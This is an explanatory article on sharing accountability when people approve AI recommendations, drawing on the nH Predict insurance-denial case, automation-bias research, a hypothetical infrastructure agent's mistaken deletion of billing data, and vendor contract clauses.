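# Sharing responsibility for AI-assisted operational decisions: dual control, disclosure of consequences and reversibility

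## What it means to approve an AI recommendation, and who gets the blame

In many organisations, an AI system now recommends operational actions, and a person approves them before they take effect. The action may be deleting old data, changing a live system, paying an invoice or ending someone's benefit. These are operational decisions, as distinct from decisions about strategy or design, and the person whose consent the organisation requires is the approver, or signatory. Sharing responsibility for such decisions means settling in advance who answers for the system's performance, the data behind it, the rules for its use, the consent and the carrying out. It also means arranging the work so that the approver can judge the recommendation. Otherwise the division of duties is mostly a formality, because the organisation can always blame someone who was in no position to make the decision.

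### The nH Predict case

One of the better documented examples is naviHealth's tool nH Predict. The company manages patients' care after they leave hospital, on behalf of insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans (the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance for older people). The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of about six million earlier patients, then estimates the length of stay and gives a target discharge date.

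In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported her case in a 2023 series for the health news outlet STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The algorithm nH Predict estimated that she would stay 16.6 days. Reviewers at naviHealth repeatedly referred to the estimate when assessing whether she still qualified for coverage. Two days before the denial, a medical director, a physician with the power to refuse coverage, cited it again in concluding that she had recovered enough. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to that month's medical notes, she was in extreme pain and could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer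 owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money.

So a physician did stand between the estimate and the denial. What the physician added to the estimate is much harder to see.

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020, after Walter's case. STAT's later articles cover the company from then on. Case managers, also called care coordinators, collect the medical records, run the tool, and either authorise more days or pass the case to a medical director. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, case managers had a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the projected days in 2022, and under 1 per cent in 2023. naviHealth measured this across patients, so ten people with 100 projected days between them could stay 101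 days at most. Former employees said that they could be disciplined and possibly dismissed for missing the target. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, lost her job in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork.

naviHealth replied that the target was one of several measures, that a miss only prompted supervisors to look into the reasons, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. The arithmetic makes that last point hard to accept in full. One extra week for one patient uses up the whole 1 per cent allowance on 700 projected days, which is about forty patients at 17 days each, unless others go home early. A case manager does not need an instruction about any particular patient to notice this.

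Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, in *Lokken*, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians. Walter was not among the plaintiffs. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to proceed (*Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part*, 2025). Those claims rest on a promise in the insurer's plan documents that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions.

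UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's fullest answer. According to the memorandum, care coordinators may approve care, but only medical directors may deny it, and they apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set the dates when they review whether a patient still qualifies. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. UnitedHealth has offered documents to show that it did not pay the directors based on how many requests they approved or denied.

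Much of both accounts can be true. A physician may issue every denial while the tool still influences when a case comes up for review, which extensions a coordinator dares to request, and what number the physician sees first. When coordinators complained in 2021 that one physician kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor told them the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", according to STAT. A senior manager said the company did not know of these complaints and trains its physicians to read the whole file. "Approving" a recommendation can mean having the power to accept or reject it, or having weighed the evidence. UnitedHealth's answer mostly establishes that physicians have the power. The dispute is about whether they weigh the evidence, which their formal authority does not show.

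The court has not settled this either. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) on the disclosure of evidence, the magistrate judge left for later the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage determinations, and told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of a whole class of patients. In September 2026, the court told the parties to propose further extensions.

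The figures on outcomes are only suggestive. The trade publication Healthcare Dive, citing a Senate subcommittee's findings, reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7 per cent to 22.7 per cent between 2019 and 2022. The insurer adopted nH Predict in those years, but it also brought in naviHealth's whole review operation and then bought the company, so the rise does not isolate the tool's effect. According to the *Lokken* complaint, patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time, but only about 0.2 per cent appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a post in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, traces these widely circulated figures to their origin. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the 90 per cent cannot be read as an error rate. The 0.2 per cent, if it is right,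 may matter more for the quality of approval, because a physician whose denials almost nobody contests will rarely find out which ones were wrong.

Medicare's regulator has since told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. This rule works only if the clinician has the time and records needed for the reassessment.

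### The parties to one decision

Walter's denial passed through several roles, and most organisations that act on AI recommendations will have the same ones.

| Party | What the party answers for | In Walter's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | How the AI system performs, including its testing, known limits and updates | naviHealth, which ran nH Predict |
| Data owner | The accuracy, currency and permitted use of the data the system relies on | naviHealth, which compiled the patient database |
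| Policy owner | The rules on what the system may do and who must approve it | Probably naviHealth and the insurer together, within Medicare's rules |
| Approver | Consent to the recommended action | A naviHealth medical director |
| Executor | Carrying out the approved action | Security Health Plan, which stopped the payments |
| Vendor | The system or service it supplies from outside | naviHealth, as the insurer's contractor |

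One company fills most of the rows. The approver worked for the vendor, so the person checking the estimate had the same employer as the people who produced it, which is an awkward arrangement. For UnitedHealth's own plans, the vendor is now a sister company, which makes the chain of responsibility shorter but no more transparent.

A person is responsible if they have a duty to do some part of the work well, and accountable if they have to answer for the outcome. A data owner may be responsible for a faulty record but not accountable for the denial it led to. An approver may be accountable for a denial even after doing everything the job allowed.

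The approver also depends on others doing their jobs. naviHealth had published no study of nH Predict's real-world performance, and it could not point STAT to any peer-reviewed test of the predicted discharge dates against what happened to patients. This gap in the model owner's work left a medical director looking at "16.6 days" with little basis for knowing whether the likely error was one day or ten. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni told STAT that patients change, often suddenly, in ways nobody can know at admission, and that the neediest would suffer from a projection built on averages.

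### Nobody answers, or the nearest person answers for everything

When six parties share a decision, it may turn out that none of them answers for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson still thought individuals could be held responsible. Holding only the person at the top or only the institution to account lets too many of them off, so Thompson preferred to ask what each official had contributed and could have done differently.

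The *Lokken* litigation contains an almost literal instance. The plaintiffs asked for the names of all employees involved in decisions to issue notices ending coverage. According to the District Court, UnitedHealth objected that this would mean naming thousands of current and former medical directors and coordinators. Further down the chain, Lynch used to tell angry families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision, while naviHealth's spokespeople maintained that the tool made no coverage decisions. All of these statements may be accurate, but a family trying to learn why the money stopped on a particular day would still struggle to find someone who could explain it.

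Blaming the human operator for a malfunction can pass for accountability, even when the operator had limited control over what the system did. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that operators of complex automated systems can come to absorb the moral and legal blame in such cases. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though in Elish's version the human absorbs the blame and the technology is protected.

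Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained through it. A backup supply could not help because somebody had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier and no indicator in the control room showed their position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that the system held too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

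Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission that investigated the accident described systemic problems, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures. Elish does not excuse the operators, whose actions plainly made things worse, but objects to blaming only them. Managers had known for weeks that the clogged pipe was giving trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Designers had built a control room that hid the state of the plant. The operators, who were at the controls, made wrong decisions because they had wrong information.

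It is unclear whether naviHealth's medical directors fit this pattern. In its defence, UnitedHealth attributes each denial entirely to them, roughly as the concept would predict. But the *Lokken* plaintiffs sued the companies and named no physician, and the judge in Walter's case faulted the insurer. Plaintiffs tend to sue well-known companies that can pay damages. An engineer who approves a bad change at two in the morning is probably less protected from blame, because the inquiry will be internal and will start with whoever approved the change.

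### Why approvers agree with the machine

Experiments on automation suggest that a conscientious approver is not enough to prevent mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which pilots in a simulator dealt with an engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. The cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, but 75 per cent of the pilots followed it. With a traditional paper checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

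A quarter of the pilots made the mistake with the paper version, so engine fires are evidently confusing in themselves, but the automated version tripled the failure rate to 75 per cent. The pilots were also trained and had the contrary evidence in front of them, whereas many people who approve AI recommendations have neither advantage.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the person never consults easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of the evidence but still defers to the machine. They treat the weak form as something close to negligence and the strong form as a misplaced transfer of trust. Showing the evidence to the approver should help with the weak form, but may do very little for the strong form because the person already knows of the evidence.

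Drawing on earlier reviews, they also list what affects the bias. It grows when a system recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, and when users aren't told how confident the system is in each case. Workload, time pressure and the way an organisation distributes accountability for the task also affect it. An approval queue tends to have the aggravating features, since it presents one specific action and a button to approve it while more requests wait. Experience does not reliably protect against the bias. In a later study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag, and in a 2023 study of mammogram reading, wrong advice from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which they keep rejecting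 a system's advice after seeing it err, even where it outperforms them. An organisation should therefore check whether its approvers are credulous instead of assuming that they are.

Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors as automation bias when workload left people no reasonable chance to check. The fault then lies with whoever set the workload. One naviHealth case manager who spoke to STAT had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly and call everyone as required.

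Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many similar requests. It can occur even when approvers don't especially trust the system and have enough time to review each request. After two hundred harmless requests, they only glance at the next one. People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps largely on their own, are clearly at risk because they face one permission request after another.

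### A company with 400 changes a day

At a hypothetical company, an AI agent proposes 400 changes a day to the computer systems. Of these, 320 are limited in scope and easy to undo. Another 72 affect systems that several teams share, but staff can undo them within an hour. The remaining 8 cannot be undone. One of the 8 would delete a storage volume, a block of disk space that servers use much as a laptop uses its hard drive. The volume looks unused but holds the only copy of the customers' billing records.

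Engineers call the number of systems or people a change could harm, or the amount of money it could lose, its blast radius. Its reversibility is whether anyone can undo its effects, and how much time, effort and money that would take. A change can have wide but brief effects, such as restarting a shared database, which may interrupt every customer for a minute. It can also harm just one person permanently, such as deleting an employee's only copy of a file. The change to the storage volume has a large blast radius and is hard to reverse, but neither is apparent from the request, which mentions only a single idle disk. For actions of this kind, some organisations use dual control, a rule that two people must approve an action before it goes ahead.

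Suppose the company sends all 400 proposals to one engineer, who has 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without a break. Staff could repair the results of 392 of them afterwards, so an engineer who approved everything unread might go weeks without visible harm and would look efficient. The engineer approves the deletion, which arrives among dozens of routine clean-ups that read just like it.

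The company's change log records the engineer's name, but several other people contributed to that deletion. The data owner kept an inventory that did not link the volume to billing. The model owner had not tested how often the agent mistakes rarely used storage for abandoned storage. The policy owner put permanent deletions in the same queue as trivial settings changes. The executor, the team that runs the deletion software, had set it to erase data immediately instead of holding it for a few days. If the agent came from a vendor, the vendor may have known of similar mistakes at other customers.

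## Dividing responsibility inside the organisation

The company can divide responsibility more fairly than it does in its change log by working backwards from an imagined loss, before it has lost anything. Its managers pick one kind of action, such as permanently deleting a storage volume, imagine that it has gone badly wrong, and list every point at which somebody could have changed the outcome. Beside each point they write the name of the person who controls it now. That person gets a duty to act there, the information needed to do so, and the power to refuse. The managers name the person who answers for the whole action last, because a company that starts with that name will probably stop there, since the question of blame will already seem settled.

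### Finding the points of control

*Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an analysis from the technology news site SiliconANGLE, divides what an AI agent does into five stages: intent, authority, action, consequence and recovery. The managers can search the stages in that order.

The company intended to stop paying for disks that nobody used. Somebody turned this into an instruction for the agent, perhaps to find volumes that no program had read for 60 days. A volume that the billing software read once a quarter then became a candidate for deletion. Somebody also gave the agent authority to request the deletion of any volume, including those with customer data. An engineer approved the action, and the deletion software erased the data at once. Nobody was responsible for checking the consequence, which was that the company could no longer issue correct bills. Nobody had planned the recovery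 either, so it was unclear who could halt further deletions at three in the morning or declare the billing system fit to use again.

The person who writes the agent's instruction and sets its permissions is often an integrator, a role missing from the usual list. Integrators connect an AI system to an organisation's existing software and ways of working. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes the role for AI systems that advise governments on whether to go to war. Integrators work between developers, who may know little about how people will use the system, and users, who may know little about how it works. When something goes wrong, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrator's choices. At the company, the integrator decided which records the agent could read and what a request would show on the engineer's screen. Even a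 perfect inventory would not have saved the billing records if the integrator had never connected the agent to it.

### A responsibility table for one deletion

For the storage volume, the search leads to the following division. The last row is for the person who answers for the whole.

| Party | Duty | Evidence left behind | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Test how often the agent proposes deleting volumes that someone still needs, and repeat the test after each update | Dated results, with the number of wrong proposals and the known blind spots | Withdraw the agent's ability to propose deletions |
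| Data owner | Record what each volume holds, which services depend on it and whether another copy exists | A dated inventory entry with a name against it | Place a hold on any volume |
| Policy owner | Keep permanent deletions out of the routine queue, and set how much time an approver has for them | The written rule, its date and the reasons for it | Suspend all permanent deletions |
| Integrator | Connect the agent to the inventory, limit its permissions and put the inventory entry into each request | A record of the settings and of a trial deletion | Disconnect the agent from the deletion software |
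| Approver | Compare the request with the inventory entry, and refuse if the entry is missing or unclear | The decision, the reason and the records consulted | Refuse this deletion without penalty |
| Executor | Confirm that the approval matches the volume, and keep the data for a set period before erasing it | A log of the command and of the final erasure | Halt the deletion until the data are gone |
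| Accountable senior manager | Make sure that every party above has a named person with the time and power to do the work | A signed list of names, and decisions on every gap that staff report | Shut the agent down |

The approver's duty is deliberately narrow. Deleting the volume means judging that nobody needs the data, and an engineer looking at a request cannot know that, whereas the data owner does, or should. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls a judgement "unowned" when AI has shaped it and no person or institution is prepared to answer for it. Ye proposes that institutions identify the decisions for which someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take charge of correcting mistakes. The engineer could meet that standard for the statement "the request matches an inventory entry that lists no dependent services", but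 not for "these data are worthless". Ye's work is a position paper about peer review and journalism and includes no experiment, but the standard is a good way to work out who should sign for each judgement.

An organisation also has to decide what role it wants the approver to play. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles a person may have in an automated decision. The person may be there to correct errors, to slow the process down, to protect the dignity of whoever the decision affects, or to bear accountability. Some are only a "warm body". Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often insert a person without specifying the role, and so set up both the person and the wider system to fail. Companies can make the same mistake. An engineer with 72 seconds per request has time to be logged as the approver but not to correct errors, so if correcting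 errors is the purpose, the policy owner has to provide more time.

Any one of the parties can stop the deletion without persuading the others. This rule suits an idle disk, because a mistaken refusal means a few more weeks of storage fees, while a mistaken approval may mean losing the billing records. The same rule would be dangerous where delay causes harm, as with an urgent security fix or a patient's treatment. In those cases the policy owner must also name who can overrule a stop, and how quickly.

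### One accountable person or several

The table divides the duties, but it leaves one person to answer for the result, and whether that is wise is open to dispute.

People who favour a single accountable person can point to the gaps between duties. After the deletion, the data owner could truthfully say that nobody had mentioned an agent that would rely on the inventory. The model owner could say that the agent performed as well as its tests had predicted. Each did a defined job and had little reason to look into the other's. A single person accountable for the loss, wherever it starts, has a reason to look into both jobs and cannot pass the question to a colleague.

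Britain's financial regulators have applied this principle for a decade. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms file statements of what each senior manager is responsible for, and most of these managers need a regulator's approval before taking up the post. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) says the regime is meant to give individuals clear responsibilities and hold them accountable. The regulators also apply it to AI. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. It made no new rules, but according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), it will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. This already affects many firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial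 Services* (2026) reports that in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80 per cent of the 105 respondents that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

The case for dividing accountability as well as duties is that several people share control. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, argues that holding people accountable for results they do not control is unfair and demoralising, and can encourage them to hide in the consensus or defend a bad forecast long after they should have dropped it. The paper is about intelligence analysts, but most of the argument applies to other work too. Such accountability can also encourage people to manipulate results. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers received a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, so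 they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the firm as a whole.

Tetlock and Mellers also point out that some harmless cases look dangerous and some dangerous cases look harmless. Where the evidence overlaps like this, no amount of pressure will prevent mistakes, though it will change which mistakes people make. An engineer who approves deletions and fears blame for a lost volume will refuse more of them, including useful ones, without getting any better at recognising the volume with the billing records. Better evidence could help the engineer recognise it, but other people control that evidence.

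The compromise in the table divides the duties but makes one senior person, who is not the approver at the screen, accountable for the outcome. It seems to work fairly well for the deletion. Suppose that person is the head of infrastructure, who gave one engineer 400 proposals a day and could have moved permanent deletions out of the common queue or paid someone to repair the inventory. The engineer could do none of these things. However, the manager could not have known about the particular volume that was deleted, and it would be harsh to treat the loss as the manager's own mistake.

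British practice offers a possible solution. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA's examples of good practice include senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their areas, and seeking expertise where they lack it. Under this approach, the company's head of infrastructure would always have to explain the loss, put it right as far as possible and change what caused it. Whether the manager also deserves punishment would depend on what steps they had taken beforehand.

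The arrangement can weaken in at least two ways. First, senior accountability may become a catch-all. A company that assigns every leftover duty to some executive will end up with many accountable people without solving the original problem. The regulators are consulting until 22 January 2027 on abolishing a post called "Other Overall Responsibility" at firms that only the FCA regulates, because they think firms have overused it and so appointed more senior managers than they need. Second, the senior manager may be too far removed to hear about problems. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. Staff had no clear way to raise risks when they emerged, and governance added later left gaps in accountability.

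Ten years of the regime show that firms can name such people, but are much weaker evidence that naming them prevents bad decisions. The regulators are loosening the regime, even where they recognise that this may increase risk, though the FCA (2026) presented the first round of changes in April as keeping the core principle of senior leader accountability. For the company's 8 permanent changes a day, making one senior person answerable for a set of divided duties seems the better choice. That would be excessive for the 320 confined and easily undone changes, which a team leader could answer for.

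### Whether answering for a decision makes people check

Psychologists have tested since the 1990s whether accountability makes approvers careful, with mixed results. If it reliably did, the company could leave most of the accountability with the engineer and would not need the table.

The errors they hoped to reduce were common. In one experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, about 40 students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that six times told them to do something their instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student resisted all six, and 23 per cent followed every one. Evidently people can doubt a machine in general and still obey it in a particular case, since the students underestimated the aid's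 reliability, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent.

The best-known result in favour of accountability comes from a flight simulation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated aid more and showed less automation bias.

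In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots performing airline-type crew tasks in a simulator and found no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who felt more accountable performed better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise linked that feeling, in students and pilots, to more checking and fewer errors. The link does not show that feeling accountable causes people to check more, since conscientious people may do more of both. Employers can impose accountability by memo, but it is not obvious how they can make staff feel accountable.

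An office task much closer to an approval queue gave a clearly negative result. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had 93 people, most of them psychology students, choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated every applicant. The researchers planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find the errors by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

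The researchers gave one group only basic instructions. They told a second group that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. They told a third group that European data protection law made them responsible for the selection and obliged them to verify the ratings, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The third group felt more responsible than the first, averaging 3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale, but did not check more. The group warned about errors did check more, and across all participants, those who checked the detailed pages more tended to make better choices.

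The sample was small and young, and the effect of a researcher's warning may fade after a month in a real job. Still, the result suggests that telling approvers what the system gets wrong may work better than telling them whose fault an error will be. In the company's case, the model owner has to tell approvers that the agent mistakes rarely used volumes for abandoned ones.

Other tests are more encouraging, within limits. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not among students who had to answer for their performance. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy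 took more time and shared more with the agent. The extra time is roughly what an approver needs, but sharing more with an agent does not show that people examined its proposals.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and offered an explanation for the uneven results. Accountability makes people think more self-critically mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares how they decided and whose own view they do not know. People tend to supply what the audience wants if they already know what that is, and they look for justifications if they have already committed themselves. *Do the Right Thing* describes a similar effect among advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, where accountability sometimes led them to stress the information that the people they answered to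 would find acceptable, which was not always the most accurate.

Much of this research separates accountability for the process, meaning how a person reached a decision, from accountability for the outcome. Process accountability is fairer to an approver, who controls the checking but not the result. However, Tetlock and Mellers note that it can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments comparing the two kinds of accountability. People who answered for their process judged better than people who answered for outcomes on fairly simple tasks, in which each clue counts separately, but not on complex tasks, in which the meaning of one clue depends on another.

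Deciding whether to delete the billing volume looks like a complex task of this kind. Low use normally suggests that a volume is safe to delete, but not when billing runs quarterly and there is no second copy. Process accountability may therefore help the engineer most with routine requests, where the company needs help least. This is another reason to have the data owner establish what the volume holds, rather than rely on a worried engineer to infer it.

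Organisations can also hold people accountable for both process and results. Tetlock and Mellers cite finance firms that let traders profit from good results within set risk limits, but may dismiss a trader who makes money by breaking them. By the same logic, an engineer who approves a permanent deletion without opening the inventory entry has failed in the job even if the volume turns out to be empty, whereas one who opened it and found a clear but false entry has done what the job required.

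### Where blame goes by default

If an organisation never writes down how responsibility is divided, people will decide for themselves after an accident. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online, in which participants held the human more responsible than the machine.

Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications. In some versions both members were human, and in others one was an AI system. Participants were not told which member was at fault. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide the responsibility between one human employee and the partner. The employee's share was 7 to 14 points higher when the partner was an AI system. In one experiment, observers gave the employee about 65 points with an AI partner and between 51 and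 54 with a human one. It made little difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely put the wrong file numbers on applications.

In some versions, participants imagined themselves as the employee. They also took on more responsibility when they worked with an AI system (59 points against 48 in one experiment), although nothing in the story suggested they had done anything wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues propose autonomy as the main explanation. Participants thought the AI system had less freedom to act otherwise, and this perception accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured it.

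The teams were imagined, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. The first experiment's result was also statistically weak, though the later ones were stronger. A more interesting limitation is that the slider had the employee at one end and the partner at the other, so participants could not assign anything to the people who had tested the system, connected it or written its rules. If an AI system bears less blame because other people constrained what it could do, one might expect some of the blame to go to them, but the experiments could not show whether it would.

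Real investigations may similarly overlook everyone except the agent and the approver, since a change log also tends to record only those two. The moral crumple zone that Elish described could then form without anyone trying to protect the technology. If approvers readily accept blame that is not theirs, managers can't count on them to complain when duties are badly divided.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In its experiment, an AI assistant intervened in the work of a human academic adviser, and responsibility appeared to stay with the adviser. However, the researchers inferred this from trust ratings and did not ask about responsibility directly. The assistant was also right every time it intervened, whereas real assistants sometimes make mistakes.

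### How the division fails

A complete table of duties can still have no effect, probably most often because someone has a duty without the authority to carry it out. A data owner who must keep the inventory accurate but cannot place a hold on a volume has no way to stop a bad deletion. An approver who has to justify each refusal to an impatient supervisor will learn to refuse less often. Managers can check for this problem by asking each person in the table when they last stopped something and what happened to them afterwards. If nobody has ever stopped anything, they may not have the power to do so in practice.

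Targets can undo the division of responsibility less visibly. naviHealth's target for lengths of stay discouraged case managers from disagreeing with nH Predict, whatever their formal duties were. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes excessive reliance on AI advice partly to such incentives, and not only to human weakness. In an experiment with 180 people, changing participants' incentives significantly reduced their reliance on wrong advice and improved the combined performance of the people and the AI system.

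A target for clearing the queue has the same effect as a target for agreement. Fifteen minutes spent tracing one idle volume takes the time needed for about twelve other proposals, so each serious check counts against an engineer whose bonus depends on the daily count. The policy owner should remove permanent deletions from that count.

Suppose the inventory entry for the billing volume names an owner who resigned two years ago. The agent's request goes to a dead address, nobody objects, and the software treats the lack of a reply as consent. British financial firms have a rule for the equivalent gap among senior managers. Travers Smith's *Reform Of The SMCR* (2026) explains that a firm that loses a senior manager now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, and that whoever covers the post in the meantime is subject to the same rules of conduct. A company could do something similar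 by attaching each duty to a post, naming a deputy, and blocking permanent deletion of any volume without a current owner. The block would inconvenience a company with a neglected inventory, but it would also give staff a reason to repair it.

The integrator is the easiest person to leave out, because good integration goes unnoticed. Müller and colleagues use Japanese naval codes in 1942 as an example of the harm bad integration can cause. American codebreakers suspected that the codeword "AF" stood for Midway, so they had a false message broadcast that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported that "AF" was short of water, which confirmed to the Americans that Midway was the target of the planned attack. Müller and colleagues attribute the failure to how people used the code, and argue that with better training the Japanese navy would have used several codewords for one place.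 In the company's case, too, the components might each pass their own tests but fail to work together.

Sometimes a company integrates AI without anyone realising. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026) points out that the FCA's publication covers AI supplied by a third party or embedded in another system, and the firm keeps its responsibilities in both cases. An update to ordinary storage software may switch on a feature that recommends deletions, without a project, a test or a decision to adopt AI. The administrator who accepted the update is then the integrator, and the company should put that person's name in the table before the first recommendation arrives.

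## What vendors answer for, by contract and by law

A company that buys an AI agent can pass much of the work, and some of the cost of mistakes, to the vendor, but very little of its duty to the people those mistakes harm. Usually only the vendor can test the model in depth, correct its faults and establish which version was running on a given day, so it makes sense for the vendor to answer for those things. The company still chooses what to use the agent for, what permissions to give it, who approves its proposals and how long that person has to review each one. It also answers to its own customers, who have no contract with the vendor.

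Some duties could fall to either the vendor or the customer, and neither ends up with them. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls this an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI. Some law applies, but nobody has clearly assigned the work of testing, monitoring and correcting a system, or nobody does it consistently. When both sides are businesses, the contract is the obvious place to assign that work.

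### Five clauses in a vendor contract

Suppose the agent at the company with 400 changes a day runs on a vendor's servers. The vendor can replace the model overnight without the company installing anything, so the first clause to ask for is one requiring notice of model changes. Say the company's spring tests found that 1 in 200 of the agent's permanent changes was wrong. At 8 permanent changes a day over 250 working days, that is about 10 bad proposals a year. If an update in September raises the rate to 1 in 40, the figure becomes 50 a year, while the engineer still relies on the spring result. A useful clause requires the vendor to give several weeks' notice, put a version number on every proposal and let the company keep the old version while it repeats its tests. A vendor that builds on another firm's model may be unable to promise continued access to the old version, but it can promise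 to pass on any notice it receives.

Access to logs matters most after a loss. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that companies' software often records what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. With such logs, the company could show that the agent proposed deleting the billing records, but not whether the agent had received the inventory entry. If the agent received the entry and ignored it, that would point to the vendor's model. If it never received the entry, that would point to the company's own integrator. The billing software reads the volume once a quarter, so three months may pass before anyone notices the loss, and a vendor that erases its logs after 30 days will have nothing to hand over. It is safer for the company to receive a copy of the logs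 with each proposal than to rely on a right to inspect the vendor's records later, when the two may be in dispute.

A third clause obliges the vendor to disclose known failure modes. The vendor may have seen the agent mistake rarely used volumes for abandoned ones at a dozen other customers. If it has no duty to tell the rest, each will learn about the problem by losing a volume. However, Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that suppliers may regard performance figures as sensitive because competitors could use them. He suggests confidentiality agreements for most such information and, for the most sensitive, a trusted third party that verifies it without passing it on. Third-party verification would reassure a buyer's lawyers more than it would help the engineer using the agent, who needs to know what the agent gets wrong.

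The vendor's help after an incident is easy to overlook while nothing has gone wrong. When a customer discovers a bad deletion, it needs the vendor to stop the agent, preserve the records and provide someone who can reproduce the decision. An ordinary support agreement may promise only a reply by the next working day, and by then the agent could have proposed another 400 changes, 8 of them permanent. The duty to help should also outlast the contract, because a customer that leaves after a disaster will still have to explain it.

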